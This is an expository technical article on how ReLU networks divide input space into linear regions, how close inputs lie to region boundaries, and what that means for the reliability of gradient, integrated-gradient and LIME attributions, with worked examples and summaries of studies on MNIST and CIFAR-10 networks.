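# Piecewise-linear neural networks and the reliability of local explanations

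## How a ReLU network is linear in pieces, and what a local explanation reads from it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Many networks, especially image classifiers, use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of ReLUs is a *piecewise-linear network*, meaning that its input space divides into regions, and on each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

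A *local explanation* explains one prediction and holds, at best, only near that input. The most common kind is the *attribution*, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a blood value, a word) a number for its share in the output. Several standard attribution methods use the slope of the linear piece that contains the input, or average the slopes of several pieces. How reliable those numbers are therefore depends partly on how wide the piece is and how much its slope differs from those of neighbouring pieces.

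Only ReLU networks and their close relatives are exactly piecewise linear. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that smooth activation functions are now the design norm. However, ResNet101, an image classifier used in its tests, is still piecewise linear. A smooth network's slope changes quickly where a ReLU network's slope would jump.

### Units, patterns and regions

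Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias. The result is the unit's *pre-activation* $z$, and the unit's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The unit is on when $z>0$ and off otherwise. Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad f=h_1-2h_2.$$

Suppose $f$ is a score for a loan application and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two numbers from the form. The *activation pattern* of an input is the list of which units are on and which are off. Two units allow four patterns, and in this network all four occur:

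| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Where | $f$ equals | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | $x_1>0,\ x_1+x_2<1$ | $x_1$ | $(1,0)$ |
| on | on | $x_1>0,\ x_1+x_2>1$ | $2-x_1-2x_2$ | $(-1,-2)$ |
| off | off | $x_1<0,\ x_1+x_2<1$ | $0$ | $(0,0)$ |
| off | on | $x_1<0,\ x_1+x_2>1$ | $2-2x_1-2x_2$ | $(-2,-2)$ |

Some activation patterns can also be impossible. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) give an example of a network with two units, one that switches on when $x+y$ exceeds $-1$ and another that switches on when it exceeds $0$. No input can turn on the second without the first, so the network has three regions rather than four.

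The literature often conflates two meanings of "region", which Hanin and Rolnick (2019) distinguish in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. An *activation region* is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. While the pattern stays fixed, every pre-activation is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so each unit contributes one linear inequality. An activation region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex. A *linear region* is a connected piece of input space that remains after removing every point where the gradient is discontinuous. It can contain several activation regions and need not be convex.

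Feeding the small network's output into one more unit, $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(f-0.1)$, shows how this happens. At $(-1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ the new unit is off and $g=0$. A path through inputs with large $x_2$ connects the two points without turning the unit on, so both lie in the same linear region. But at $(1,0)$, halfway along the straight line between them, $g$ is 0.9. Four activation regions have merged into one linear region that is not convex. Hanin and Rolnick's main example is a larger version of this, in which ReLUs zero out a whole layer. They also prove that for typical weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the distinction rarely changes a count. The terminology is more likely to cause confusion. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) uses "linear region" for what is here called an activation region, and "complete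 linear region" for what is here called a linear region.

A *region boundary* is the set of inputs at which some unit switches and the gradient can jump. For a unit in the first layer, this is a flat hyperplane (a line in two dimensions). For a unit in a later layer, it is bent, with a kink wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, note that such a surface can intersect itself or consist of disconnected pieces. They also prove that in a fully connected ReLU network with $d$ inputs, an activation region has on average at most $2d$ neighbours, whatever the width and depth (the theorem excludes only a negligible set of degenerate weights). For such a network that takes 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the average region therefore has at most 1,568 neighbours, each differing from it in the state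 of a single unit. Trained networks have a great many regions, though far fewer than the theoretical maximum.

### The linear function inside a region

The linear function of a region comes out of the weights by ordinary matrix multiplication. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices $W^1,W^2,W^3$ and biases $b^1,b^2,b^3$. At a given input $x$, write the on/off states of layer $l$ as a diagonal matrix $D^l$ with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Applying the ReLU is then the same as multiplying by $D^l$, because a 1 keeps the pre-activation and a 0 deletes it. So

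$$f(x)=W^3D^2\big(W^2D^1(W^1x+b^1)+b^2\big)+b^3 .$$

Multiplying out gives $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, with

$$w^\top=W^3D^2W^2D^1W^1,\qquad b=W^3D^2W^2D^1b^1+W^3D^2b^2+b^3 .$$

Inside an activation region the masks $D^1$ and $D^2$ do not change, so neither do $w$ and $b$. There, $f$ is exactly a linear function plus the constant $b$, and its gradient is $w$. Sattelberg and colleagues perform the same operation by zeroing the rows of each matrix that belong to inactive units and then multiplying the matrices together. With several outputs, each row of the product is the gradient of one output. The argument does not require fully connected layers. Lee and colleagues count convolutional, residual and recurrent networks as piecewise linear if their activation functions are piecewise linear.

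The small network has a first-layer matrix with rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, biases $0$ and $-1$, and output weights $(1,-2)$. At the input $A=(0.60,\,0.39)$, the pre-activation of $h_2$ is $-0.01$, so the mask removes the second row, leaving $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$. The output is $0.60$. At $B=(0.60,\,0.41)$, the pre-activation of $h_2$ is $+0.01$, so the mask keeps both rows, which gives $w=(1,0)-2\,(1,1)=(-1,-2)$ and $b=2$. The output is $-0.60-0.82+2=0.58$.

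The output has changed by 0.02, while the gradient has gone from positive in $x_1$ and zero in the other input to negative in both.

This behaviour is general at a boundary. Let $z_j$ be the pre-activation of the unit that switches, and let $c_j$ be the slope of the network's output with respect to that unit's output. On the boundary $z_j=0$, so the unit adds nothing whether it counts as on or off, and the network's output is continuous. But the gradient gains the whole vector $c_j\nabla z_j$ as soon as $z_j$ is positive. In the small network that vector is $-2\,(1,1)=(-2,-2)$, and it would be the same if $B$ were only a millionth past the line.

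### How near the next region is

The distance from an input to the nearest boundary has a closed form. Within the current activation region each pre-activation is linear, so $z_j(x')=z_j(x)+\nabla z_j(x)\cdot(x'-x)$. Setting this to zero gives a hyperplane, and the distance from a point to a hyperplane is elementary geometry. The nearest boundary is the closest of these hyperplanes:

$$\text{distance}(x)=\min_{\text{units } j}\frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert\nabla z_j(x)\rVert}.$$

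The formula gives the correct minimum even though the true boundaries bend and it extends each hyperplane beyond the region where that hyperplane is valid. Until the path from $x$ reaches the first hyperplane, no unit has switched and every linear formula still holds, so the first hyperplane it meets is a real boundary.

The two candidate radii at $A$ are $0.60/1=0.60$ for $h_1$ and $0.01/\sqrt2\approx0.007$ for $h_2$. The smaller value sets the limit, so the explanation at $A$ is valid in a disc of radius about 0.007.

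Lee and colleagues derive the formula and note that it measures the distance to a change of activation pattern. This is only a lower bound on the distance to a change of linear function, because two neighbouring patterns can compute the same function. The linear function is therefore guaranteed to stay the same within the measured distance. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) uses the same expression, and in its networks for handwritten digits the typical distance was roughly one divided by the number of units.

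### Four ways to explain one prediction

**The gradient.** The simplest attribution is $w$ itself:

$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced gradient explanations for image classifiers. It approximates the class score near an image $I_0$ as $w\cdot I+b$ and displays the size of each component of $w$ as a map over the pixels. The gradient shows which features need the least change to move the score the most. In a ReLU network, this approximation is exact up to the first boundary but is not guaranteed to hold beyond it. An applicant at $A$ who takes the gradient as advice will try to raise $x_1$. This increases the score until $x_1=0.61$, where the score peaks at 0.61. By $x_1=0.70$, the score has fallen to 0.52.

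**Gradient times input.** This attribution multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

$$\phi_i(x)=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It therefore estimates how much the present input values contributed to the output, while the gradient alone measures how the output responds to small changes in them. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. Let future capital be $1.05x_1+10x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The gradient is nearly ten times larger for the second investment, so another dollar would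 earn more there. But the first investment accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital and the second for only \$10,000.

In that example the model is linear and both answers are sound. In the small network, gradient times input at $B$ is $(-0.60,-0.82)$, which is a poor estimate of what happens when each input is set to zero. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 0.58 to 0, so its true contribution by that measure is $+0.58$, opposite in sign to the attribution. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output by 0.02, where the attribution implies 0.82. The errors arise because the slope at $B$ holds for only a small fraction of the distance to zero, but the method extrapolates it over the whole distance. At $A$ the same method gives $(0.60,0)$, which is exactly right, but a reader can't tell from the attributions alone which one is accurate.

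**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a different failure. Their example is $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy is to choose a *reference point* $x'$ (also called the baseline; for images often a black one) and to average the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

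$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

These attributions divide the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the reference point $x'$ among the features. They add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called *completeness*.

In a ReLU network the integral is an average of region gradients, each weighted by the fraction of the line that lies in its region. With $x'=(0,0)$, the line to $B$ spends 99 percent of its length in $A$'s region and the last 1 percent in $B$'s own. The result is about $(0.588,-0.008)$, compared with $(0.60,0)$ at $A$, so the reversal disappears. The drawback is that the numbers at $B$ almost entirely describe a region that $B$ is not in, so they don't show what a small change to $B$ would do. The result also depends on the choice of $x'$. Averaging doesn't fix every case, either. At $A$ both the gradient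 and integrated gradients give $x_2$ exactly zero, yet once $x_2$ rises by more than 0.01, the score falls at twice the rate that $x_2$ rises. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes this kind of failure for ReLU units in general, where a zero slope shows that the function is flat at that point but not that the feature is unimportant.

**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, do without gradients. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input by switching components off (words deleted, patches of an image greyed out), runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

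$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of components it keeps, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. $G$ is usually a family of linear models with few terms, whose coefficients serve as the attribution. LIME finds the simple rule that best reproduces the model's behaviour over this particular set of altered copies. For $B$ there are four copies, with outputs 0.58, 0.60, 0 and 0, and a linear fit with an intercept and equal weights gives coefficients $(0.59,-0.01)$. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) explains why these are close to integrated gradients. It derives an approximation in which LIME's coefficient for a patch of an image is the sum of integrated gradients over that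 patch.

| | At $A$, output 0.60 | At $B$, output 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(-1,\ -2)$ |
| Gradient times input | $(0.60,\ 0)$ | $(-0.60,\ -0.82)$ |
| Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ | $(0.60,\ 0)$ | $(0.588,\ -0.008)$ |
| LIME, equal weights | $(0.60,\ 0)$ | $(0.59,\ -0.01)$ |

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that all four methods fit a linear model to $f$ and differ only in the neighbourhood over which they fit it and in how they measure error. The gradient uses a vanishingly small ball, integrated gradients the line to the reference point, and LIME the set of switched-off copies. Changing the neighbourhood can change the explanation. For example, one variant of LIME on their list perturbs the input with Gaussian noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, its expected coefficients are about $(0.06,-0.94)$ at $A$ and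 $(-0.06,-1.06)$ at $B$. At both points, $x_1$ now hardly matters and $x_2$ counts heavily against the applicant, a result that appears nowhere in the table. Han and colleagues prove that however well a linear explanation fits on one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst error is at least the distance between the model and the family of linear functions.

Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero reference point coincide on a linear model. The plain gradient differs from them, as the example of the two investments showed. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers any attribution that is complete, is linear in the model and gives nothing to features the model ignores. It shows that on a smooth model, such an attribution equals the gradient times the difference from the reference point,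 plus a remainder. If the attribution also varies in a controlled way with the model, the largest second derivative bounds the remainder. The paper extends the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks and letting the smoothing shrink. But the second derivative at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, so the bound does not guarantee that the methods approximately agree for an input whose surroundings include a boundary.

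Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from results like these that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually an ill-posed question. That seems right for conflicts between methods, since different methods address different questions. But it does not resolve the conflict between $A$ and $B$, where a single method with unchanged settings gives opposite explanations for two inputs that the model treats almost alike. Both gradients are exact, each over a radius of 0.007.

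The inputs that need explaining are a biased sample, which is a problem for anyone who oversees a model. People usually ask about unusual cases, which are often unlike the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) argues that ReLU networks can still make very confident predictions on such inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the gap between validation data and real-world data as one reason to inspect individual explanations, so the explanations have to work on these inputs in particular. Other inputs come from people with a stake in the outcome. An applicant who wants the reviewer to ignore $x_2$ can report 0.39 instead of 0.41. The score then rises by 0.02, and the gradient the reviewer sees gives $x_2$ a weight of zero.

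## Counting linear regions in networks trained on handwritten digits

Early theorists mostly studied the maximum number of linear regions that a network of a given size could have, which grows exponentially with depth. If trained networks came near this maximum, a typical region could be too small for an explanation to cover anything of interest. In 2019 Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their counts were far below the maximum, but the boundaries between regions still lay very close to the images.

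### The theoretical maximum

A network with $N$ units, each on or off, has at most $2^N$ activation patterns and therefore at most $2^N$ regions. How close it can get to that limit depends on how its units are arranged. A single hidden layer draws one flat boundary per unit, and $m$ flat boundaries cut a $d$-dimensional space into at most $\sum_{s=0}^{d}\binom{m}{s}$ pieces, or $m+1$ when there is only one input. Extra layers can raise the number much faster, because a later layer can cut every piece made by earlier layers.

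Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built the standard example out of blocks of three units. Each block computes a triangle that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=\tfrac12$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$:

$$m(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)\big).$$

A second copy of the block takes the first block's output, $m(x)$, as its input. As $x$ moves from 0 to $\tfrac12$, $m(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so the second block traces a complete triangle. As $x$ moves on to 1, $m(x)$ falls back to 0 and the second block traces another triangle. Each further block doubles the number of teeth, so $k$ blocks produce a sawtooth with $2^k$ straight pieces from $3k$ units. Adding two functions with $p$ and $q$ pieces gives at most $p+q$ pieces, whereas feeding one into the other can give $pq$.

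With 64 blocks, or 192 units, the sawtooth has $2^{64}$ pieces, about 18 quintillion. Telgarsky proved that shallow networks need far more units to imitate it. For example, the deep network perfectly classifies $2^{64}$ evenly spaced inputs with alternating labels, but a two-layer network needs more than 750 million units in each layer to get fewer than a sixth of them wrong.

But the construction is fragile. Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, and most of the pieces disappeared. The doubling works only if every tooth runs the full height from 0 to 1, so that it crosses the next block's fold at $\tfrac12$ once on the way up and once on the way down. Noise shortens some teeth and moves the folds, and the next block does not double a tooth that no longer crosses its fold.

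*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by measuring a network by a norm of its weights rather than by its number of units. On that measure, the sawtooth's advantage from depth disappears. If the triangle is scaled to at most a sixth of its original height, feeding it into itself produces only a smaller triangle, with no oscillation. An exponential number of pieces therefore requires large, precisely set weights, and no part of ordinary training is designed to produce such weights.

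The $2^N$ bound is also looser than necessary for a line or a plane through the input space. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018) proved that the maximum number of regions for a network with one input and layers of $n_1,\dots,n_L$ units (at least three in each) is $(n_1+1)\cdots(n_L+1)$. Restricting a network to a line gives a network with one input, so a line can cross at most $65^3=274{,}625$ regions in a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. For a plane, their general bound gives about 9 billion.

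### Counts along lines and planes

Hanin and Rolnick counted regions exactly, by adding one unit at a time from the first layer to the last. A line through input space starts as a single piece. On each existing piece, the new unit's pre-activation is linear, so its signs at the two ends show whether it passes through zero in between. If it does, the piece splits at that point. In a plane, the pieces are polygons, and the signs at the corners show whether the unit splits them. The method computes every crossing, so it finds small regions that a method testing sample points could miss.

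The networks were fully connected, with 784 inputs and various widths and depths, and they reached 95 to 98 percent accuracy on test images. To count regions along lines, Hanin and Rolnick drew 100 lines in each of six training runs, each through the origin and a randomly chosen training image. Before training, the number of regions on a line was very close to $N$, the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and never moved far from its starting value over 20 passes through the data.

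Hanin and Rolnick counted the linear regions on planes through the origin and two training images. At the start of training, each plane had about $N^2/2$ regions, where $N$ is the number of units in the network. During training, the count again fell slightly and then recovered. Networks with the same number of units had similar counts regardless of depth.

For the distance to the nearest boundary, they sampled 10,000 random points whose pixels had the same means and variances as MNIST images. The average distance stayed roughly between $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training, and repeating the measurement on real training and test images gave similar results. For a network with three layers of 64 units, the rules give these values:

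| | Rule | Value for $N=192$ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions on a line | $N$ | about 192 | 274,625 |
| Regions in a plane | $N^2/2$ | about 18,000 | about 9 billion |
| Regions in the whole input space | none measured | unknown | $2^{192}\approx 6\times10^{57}$ |
| Distance to the nearest boundary | $0.4/N$ to $1.5/N$ | 0.002 to 0.008 | |

The distances are averages, and in a network with four layers of 16 units, the distance varied by many orders of magnitude between points. Some inputs therefore lie almost exactly on a boundary, like the loan applicant at $A$.

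Reading digits is an easy task, and a network might need more regions for a harder one. To test this, Hanin and Rolnick replaced a share of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can only memorise. They also trained networks of 96 units, for which the rule predicts $96^2/2=4{,}608$ regions, to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. More memorisation produced more regions, but only by a small factor, and training failed at the most demanding setting. Changing the learning rate or the size of the initial weights made little difference. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) links rising task complexity to reduced use of regions, which is also evidence against the idea that networks use more regions for harder tasks.

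### Why each unit adds only a few boundaries

A unit creates a boundary on a line wherever it switches. Let $s(t)$ be the unit's weighted sum, without the bias, at position $t$ on the line. The unit switches where $s(t)$ crosses a fixed threshold, the negative of the bias. For a unit in the first layer, $s$ changes at a constant rate, so it crosses the threshold at most once. For a unit in a later layer, $s$ can have hundreds of kinks, but the unit switches many times only if $s$ repeatedly rises and falls through the threshold.

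The expected number of crossings is easy to calculate if the threshold is random with density $\rho$. Over a short step $dt$ the sum moves by $|s'(t)|\,dt$, and the chance that the threshold lies in the stretch just covered is $\rho(s(t))\,|s'(t)|\,dt$. Adding up the steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{switches}]=\int \mathbb{E}\big[\,|s'(t)|\;\rho(s(t))\,\big]\,dt .$$

If slopes are moderate and thresholds don't cluster at one value, each neuron adds a modest constant number of boundaries per unit of length. Depth affects this number only through the slopes, and the usual random starting weights keep the typical slope about the same in every layer. A neuron in the tenth layer therefore adds about as many boundaries as one in the first. This argument doesn't apply to the sawtooth, because its slopes double with every block, up to $2^k$, and its folds sit exactly where all the teeth cross.

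The count for a plane follows from the same reasoning. Suppose each unit adds one straight line to the plane. The $k$-th line crosses the $k-1$ earlier ones, which divide it into $k$ stretches, and each stretch splits one region in two. So $N$ lines make $1+N(N+1)/2$ regions, or 18,529 for 192 units. The boundaries of a deep network bend, but the measured counts show that on average they divide a plane into about as many regions as straight lines would.

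Hanin and Rolnick proved a general version. For a network with $d$ inputs and $N \geq d$ units, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most $(TN)^d/d!$, where the constant $T$ depends on the slopes and on how tightly the biases cluster. The theorem covers any sufficiently large cube of inputs and allows weights that depend on one another, as they do after training. But it does not guarantee that $T$ stays small while the network learns, as Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge, so the evidence for trained networks comes from the measurements rather than the theorem.

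Hanin and Rolnick measured a ratio of regions to units close to 1 along a line at the start of training, but did not prove that value. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) later proved it for random networks with one input in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*. They showed that as the layers become very wide, the expected number of regions is the number of units plus one, up to a correction that becomes negligible by comparison.

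### A boundary close by, but few on any path

The low line counts make integrated gradients easier to compute accurately. If black pixels have the value zero, the method's path from a black reference image to a digit lies on the line through the origin and that digit. In a network of 192 units, the explanation is therefore an average over at most about 192 different gradients, few enough to compute one by one. That would be infeasible if the path crossed anything like the sawtooth's 18 quintillion pieces, and sampling a few hundred points along it would miss nearly all of them.

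The distances to a boundary are so short that the plain gradient is guaranteed to stay exactly the same only under changes much smaller than any that matter to a person looking at the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by one grey level, or 1/255, moves the image by 0.004, which is already within the typical range of these distances. Changing every pixel by one grey level moves the image by 0.11, and nobody would notice the difference.

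An infinite line crosses only 192 regions, even though the nearest boundary is a few thousandths away, because that boundary can lie in any direction. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary, so the distance to the boundary along it is typically at least $\sqrt{784}=28$ times the shortest distance. Random noise therefore usually has to move an image a good deal further than 0.008 before it crosses any boundary, while a change computed to follow the shortest path does not.

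The guaranteed distance also roughly halves when the number of units doubles, and a naive extrapolation to a million units puts the nearest boundary about a millionth away. This extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence, since Hanin and Rolnick expected their results to carry over to convolutional and residual networks but had not checked the details. The constants 0.4 and 1.5 are specific to MNIST and this way of training. The number of regions alone doesn't determine any distance, because multiplying all of a network's biases by ten enlarges the whole pattern of regions tenfold without changing their number. A nearby boundary makes a local explanation less reliable only if the gradient changes much on the other side, which must be measured separately.

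### Counting every region

The reduction in regions found on lines and planes does not automatically extend to the whole 784-dimensional input space. When a network has fewer units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's theorem allows up to $2^N$ regions per unit of volume, where $N$ is the number of units, so it guarantees no reduction. A single hidden layer of 192 units with random weights cuts a 784-dimensional space into exactly $2^{192}$ regions, because each new boundary can pass through all the existing regions. Serra and colleagues proved that with this many inputs, dividing the units among several equal layers lowers the maximum number of regions, although depth is usually associated with more regions. The claim that trained networks have surprisingly few regions is therefore supported only on the paths and planes where regions have been counted, not across a digit classifier's whole input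 space.

Serra and colleagues did count every region for some very small networks, by turning the question into an integer program, a search over variables that include on/off choices. They split each unit's pre-activation into a positive and a negative part, $z=h-\bar h$ with both parts at least zero, and add a switch $\delta$ that equals 0 or 1:

$$h\le M\delta,\qquad \bar h\le M(1-\delta),$$

where $M$ is a large constant. If $\delta=1$, the negative part must vanish and the unit is on. If $\delta=0$, the positive part vanishes and the unit is off. Every combination of switches that some image with pixels between 0 and 1 can satisfy is a region, and the solver lists them all. A further condition, that units counted as on have strictly positive output, prevents the solver from counting an image on a boundary twice.

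They counted the linear regions of MNIST networks with 22 hidden units in two layers, training ten networks for each way of dividing the units. A narrow first layer reduced the number of regions more than a narrow second layer did, because it compresses the image to a few numbers and later layers can't recover the lost dimensions. Where no layer was very narrow, networks with more regions tended to be more accurate. Counting took more than 400,000 times as long for the slowest division of units as for the fastest.

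Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that better software is unlikely to solve the problem of counting regions. Exact counting is #P-hard even for one hidden layer, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of counting problems that experts believe have no fast method. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the network has more than one linear region is NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor.

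They also found six different definitions of a region in the literature. One small network in their paper has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition, so counts from different studies are strictly comparable only if the definitions match. For typical weights, however, the choice between activation regions and linear regions makes little difference.

These results describe the worst case and the whole input space, but explaining one prediction requires neither. Computing the distance to the nearest boundary takes one pass over the units, and counting regions along a line is quick when the line crosses few of them. Stargalla and colleagues list several other methods, including Gaines and Bi's, that start with one region and then visit its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025)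 describes a 2020 algorithm by Zhu and colleagues that gives an upper bound on the number of regions near a chosen data point.

### Where the boundaries lie relative to the data

Training could move a network's regions without changing their number. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, looked for such a shift in an MNIST network that classified all its training images correctly. They followed closed loops through the input space and counted how many units switched between successive sample points. One loop was a random ellipse far from any digit, another passed through three training images of different digits, and a third passed through three of the same digit. Units switched less often close to the training images than away from them. A plot of the last hidden layer's boundaries also showed that, after training, the images lay in areas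 with few boundaries.

This seems to conflict with Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the nearest boundary is about as far from real images as from random points. But the measurements differ. Hanin and Rolnick's random points had the pixel means and variances of real digits, while the random ellipse did not resemble the data at all. They also measured the distance to the single nearest boundary, which can stay small while the number of boundaries in the wider neighbourhood falls. Hanin and Rolnick noticed a slight shift towards larger regions during training and considered it consistent with the earlier result. Most likely, training reduces the number of boundaries around the data without removing them all.

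*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) also compares line segments by class. Before training, a formula for random weights accurately predicts how many units switch along segments through held-out data. After training, the counts differ from their initial values, and how they differ depends strongly on whether a segment joins two images of the same class, joins images of different classes or leaves the data. Reporting a single number, such as $N$ regions per line, therefore leaves out differences that matter when the line is the path of an explanation. These classifiers all learned from labelled images; *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) extends the study of regions to networks that learn without labels.

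Very long training produces a larger change. In 2024 Humayun and colleagues reported that, long after a network has fitted its training data, the number of regions near the data drops sharply and the boundaries gather around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Patel and Montúfar set out to explain this. They define *local complexity* as the expected amount of region boundary per unit of volume around a data point, after adding a little random noise to the biases. It is the same product of slope and threshold density as in the calculation above, summed over the units and averaged over the data:

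$$\mathrm{LC}\approx\sum_{\text{units } j}\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert\nabla s_j(x)\rVert\;\rho_j(s_j(x))\,\big],$$

where the sum leaves out any unit that has no effect on the output at $x$. They trained a network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training the local complexity fell, and the network became harder to fool with small deliberate changes to the image. They also proved that smaller weights put a lower ceiling on local complexity, and in their experiments networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights tended to end with fewer boundaries near the data.

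The effect is real but narrow in scope, having appeared in small networks trained on a fraction of MNIST for far longer than accuracy required. When the starting weights were the usual size, local complexity still fell late in training, but the average size of the gradient sometimes rose. The function can therefore get steeper around an image even as the number of boundaries near it falls.

Where the shift does occur, it helps least with the unusual cases that reviewers tend to ask about. A clearly written 7 lies in an area with fewer regions, so its gradient stays the same over a longer distance. An ambiguous digit that the network could almost as easily have classified as a 1 lies near the decision boundary, where the regions are densest.

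## How much neighbouring regions differ in image classifiers

In image classifiers, the gradient usually changes little across a region boundary, so an explanation can still be reliable when the image is close to a boundary. But the changes add up with distance, at a rate that depends on the network's depth, architecture and training.

### What a single boundary changes

When a unit switches on, the network's gradient gains the vector $c_j\nabla z_j$, where $c_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to the unit. This slope is the sum, over all routes from the unit to the output that pass only through units that are on, of the product of the weights along each route. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* proves that with random weights this sum is zero only if some later layer is entirely off, which has probability $2^{-n}$ for a layer of $n$ units.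 Almost every boundary therefore changes the gradient.

A rough calculation suggests that the gradient changes less between neighbouring regions when more units are on. For any hidden layer, the gradient of the whole network is the sum of $c_j\nabla z_j$ over the units in that layer that are on. If $m$ units are on and the weights are random, these $m$ vectors have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so their sum is about $\sqrt m$ times as long as each vector. When another unit turns on, its vector turns the gradient by about $1/\sqrt m$ radians. In the small loan-scoring network, only one unit was on at $A$, and crossing the boundary reversed the sign of a slope. In a layer of 1,024 units with half of them on, the angle is about 2.5 degrees. The *cosine similarity* of the two gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones, $-1$ for opposite ones) is then 0.999.

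In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose regions as the basic units for interpreting a network. They rely on a similar expectation, that nearby regions compute similar functions and so have similar meanings. But training makes the weights neither random nor independent, so the expectation needs to be tested by measuring trained networks.

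### Gradients in the regions around a digit

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the gradients directly. They trained three versions of a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST. One version was plain, one used *batch normalisation*, which rescales each unit's pre-activations to a standard mean and spread, and one used *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They trained each version at two learning rates (the size of the training steps), and all six networks classified between 97.5 and 98.3 percent of test images correctly.

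They moved from each of 1,000 test images in 100 random directions, up to a distance of 0.2, and recorded every region they entered. In each region they took the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores and compared it with the same gradient at the original image. The cosine similarities were high in all versions, and slightly lower with batch normalisation. They repeated the test on convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and similarity was again high, although both batch normalisation and dropout lowered it.

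Zhang and Wu scaled pixel values to run from $-1$ to $1$, so changing every pixel by one grey level moves a digit by 0.22. A person therefore couldn't see any change within their neighbourhood. Hanin and Rolnick's rule would still put the nearest boundary in a network of 3,072 units only about a thousandth or less away, so the gradient remains a good approximation hundreds of times further out than it is guaranteed to be exact.

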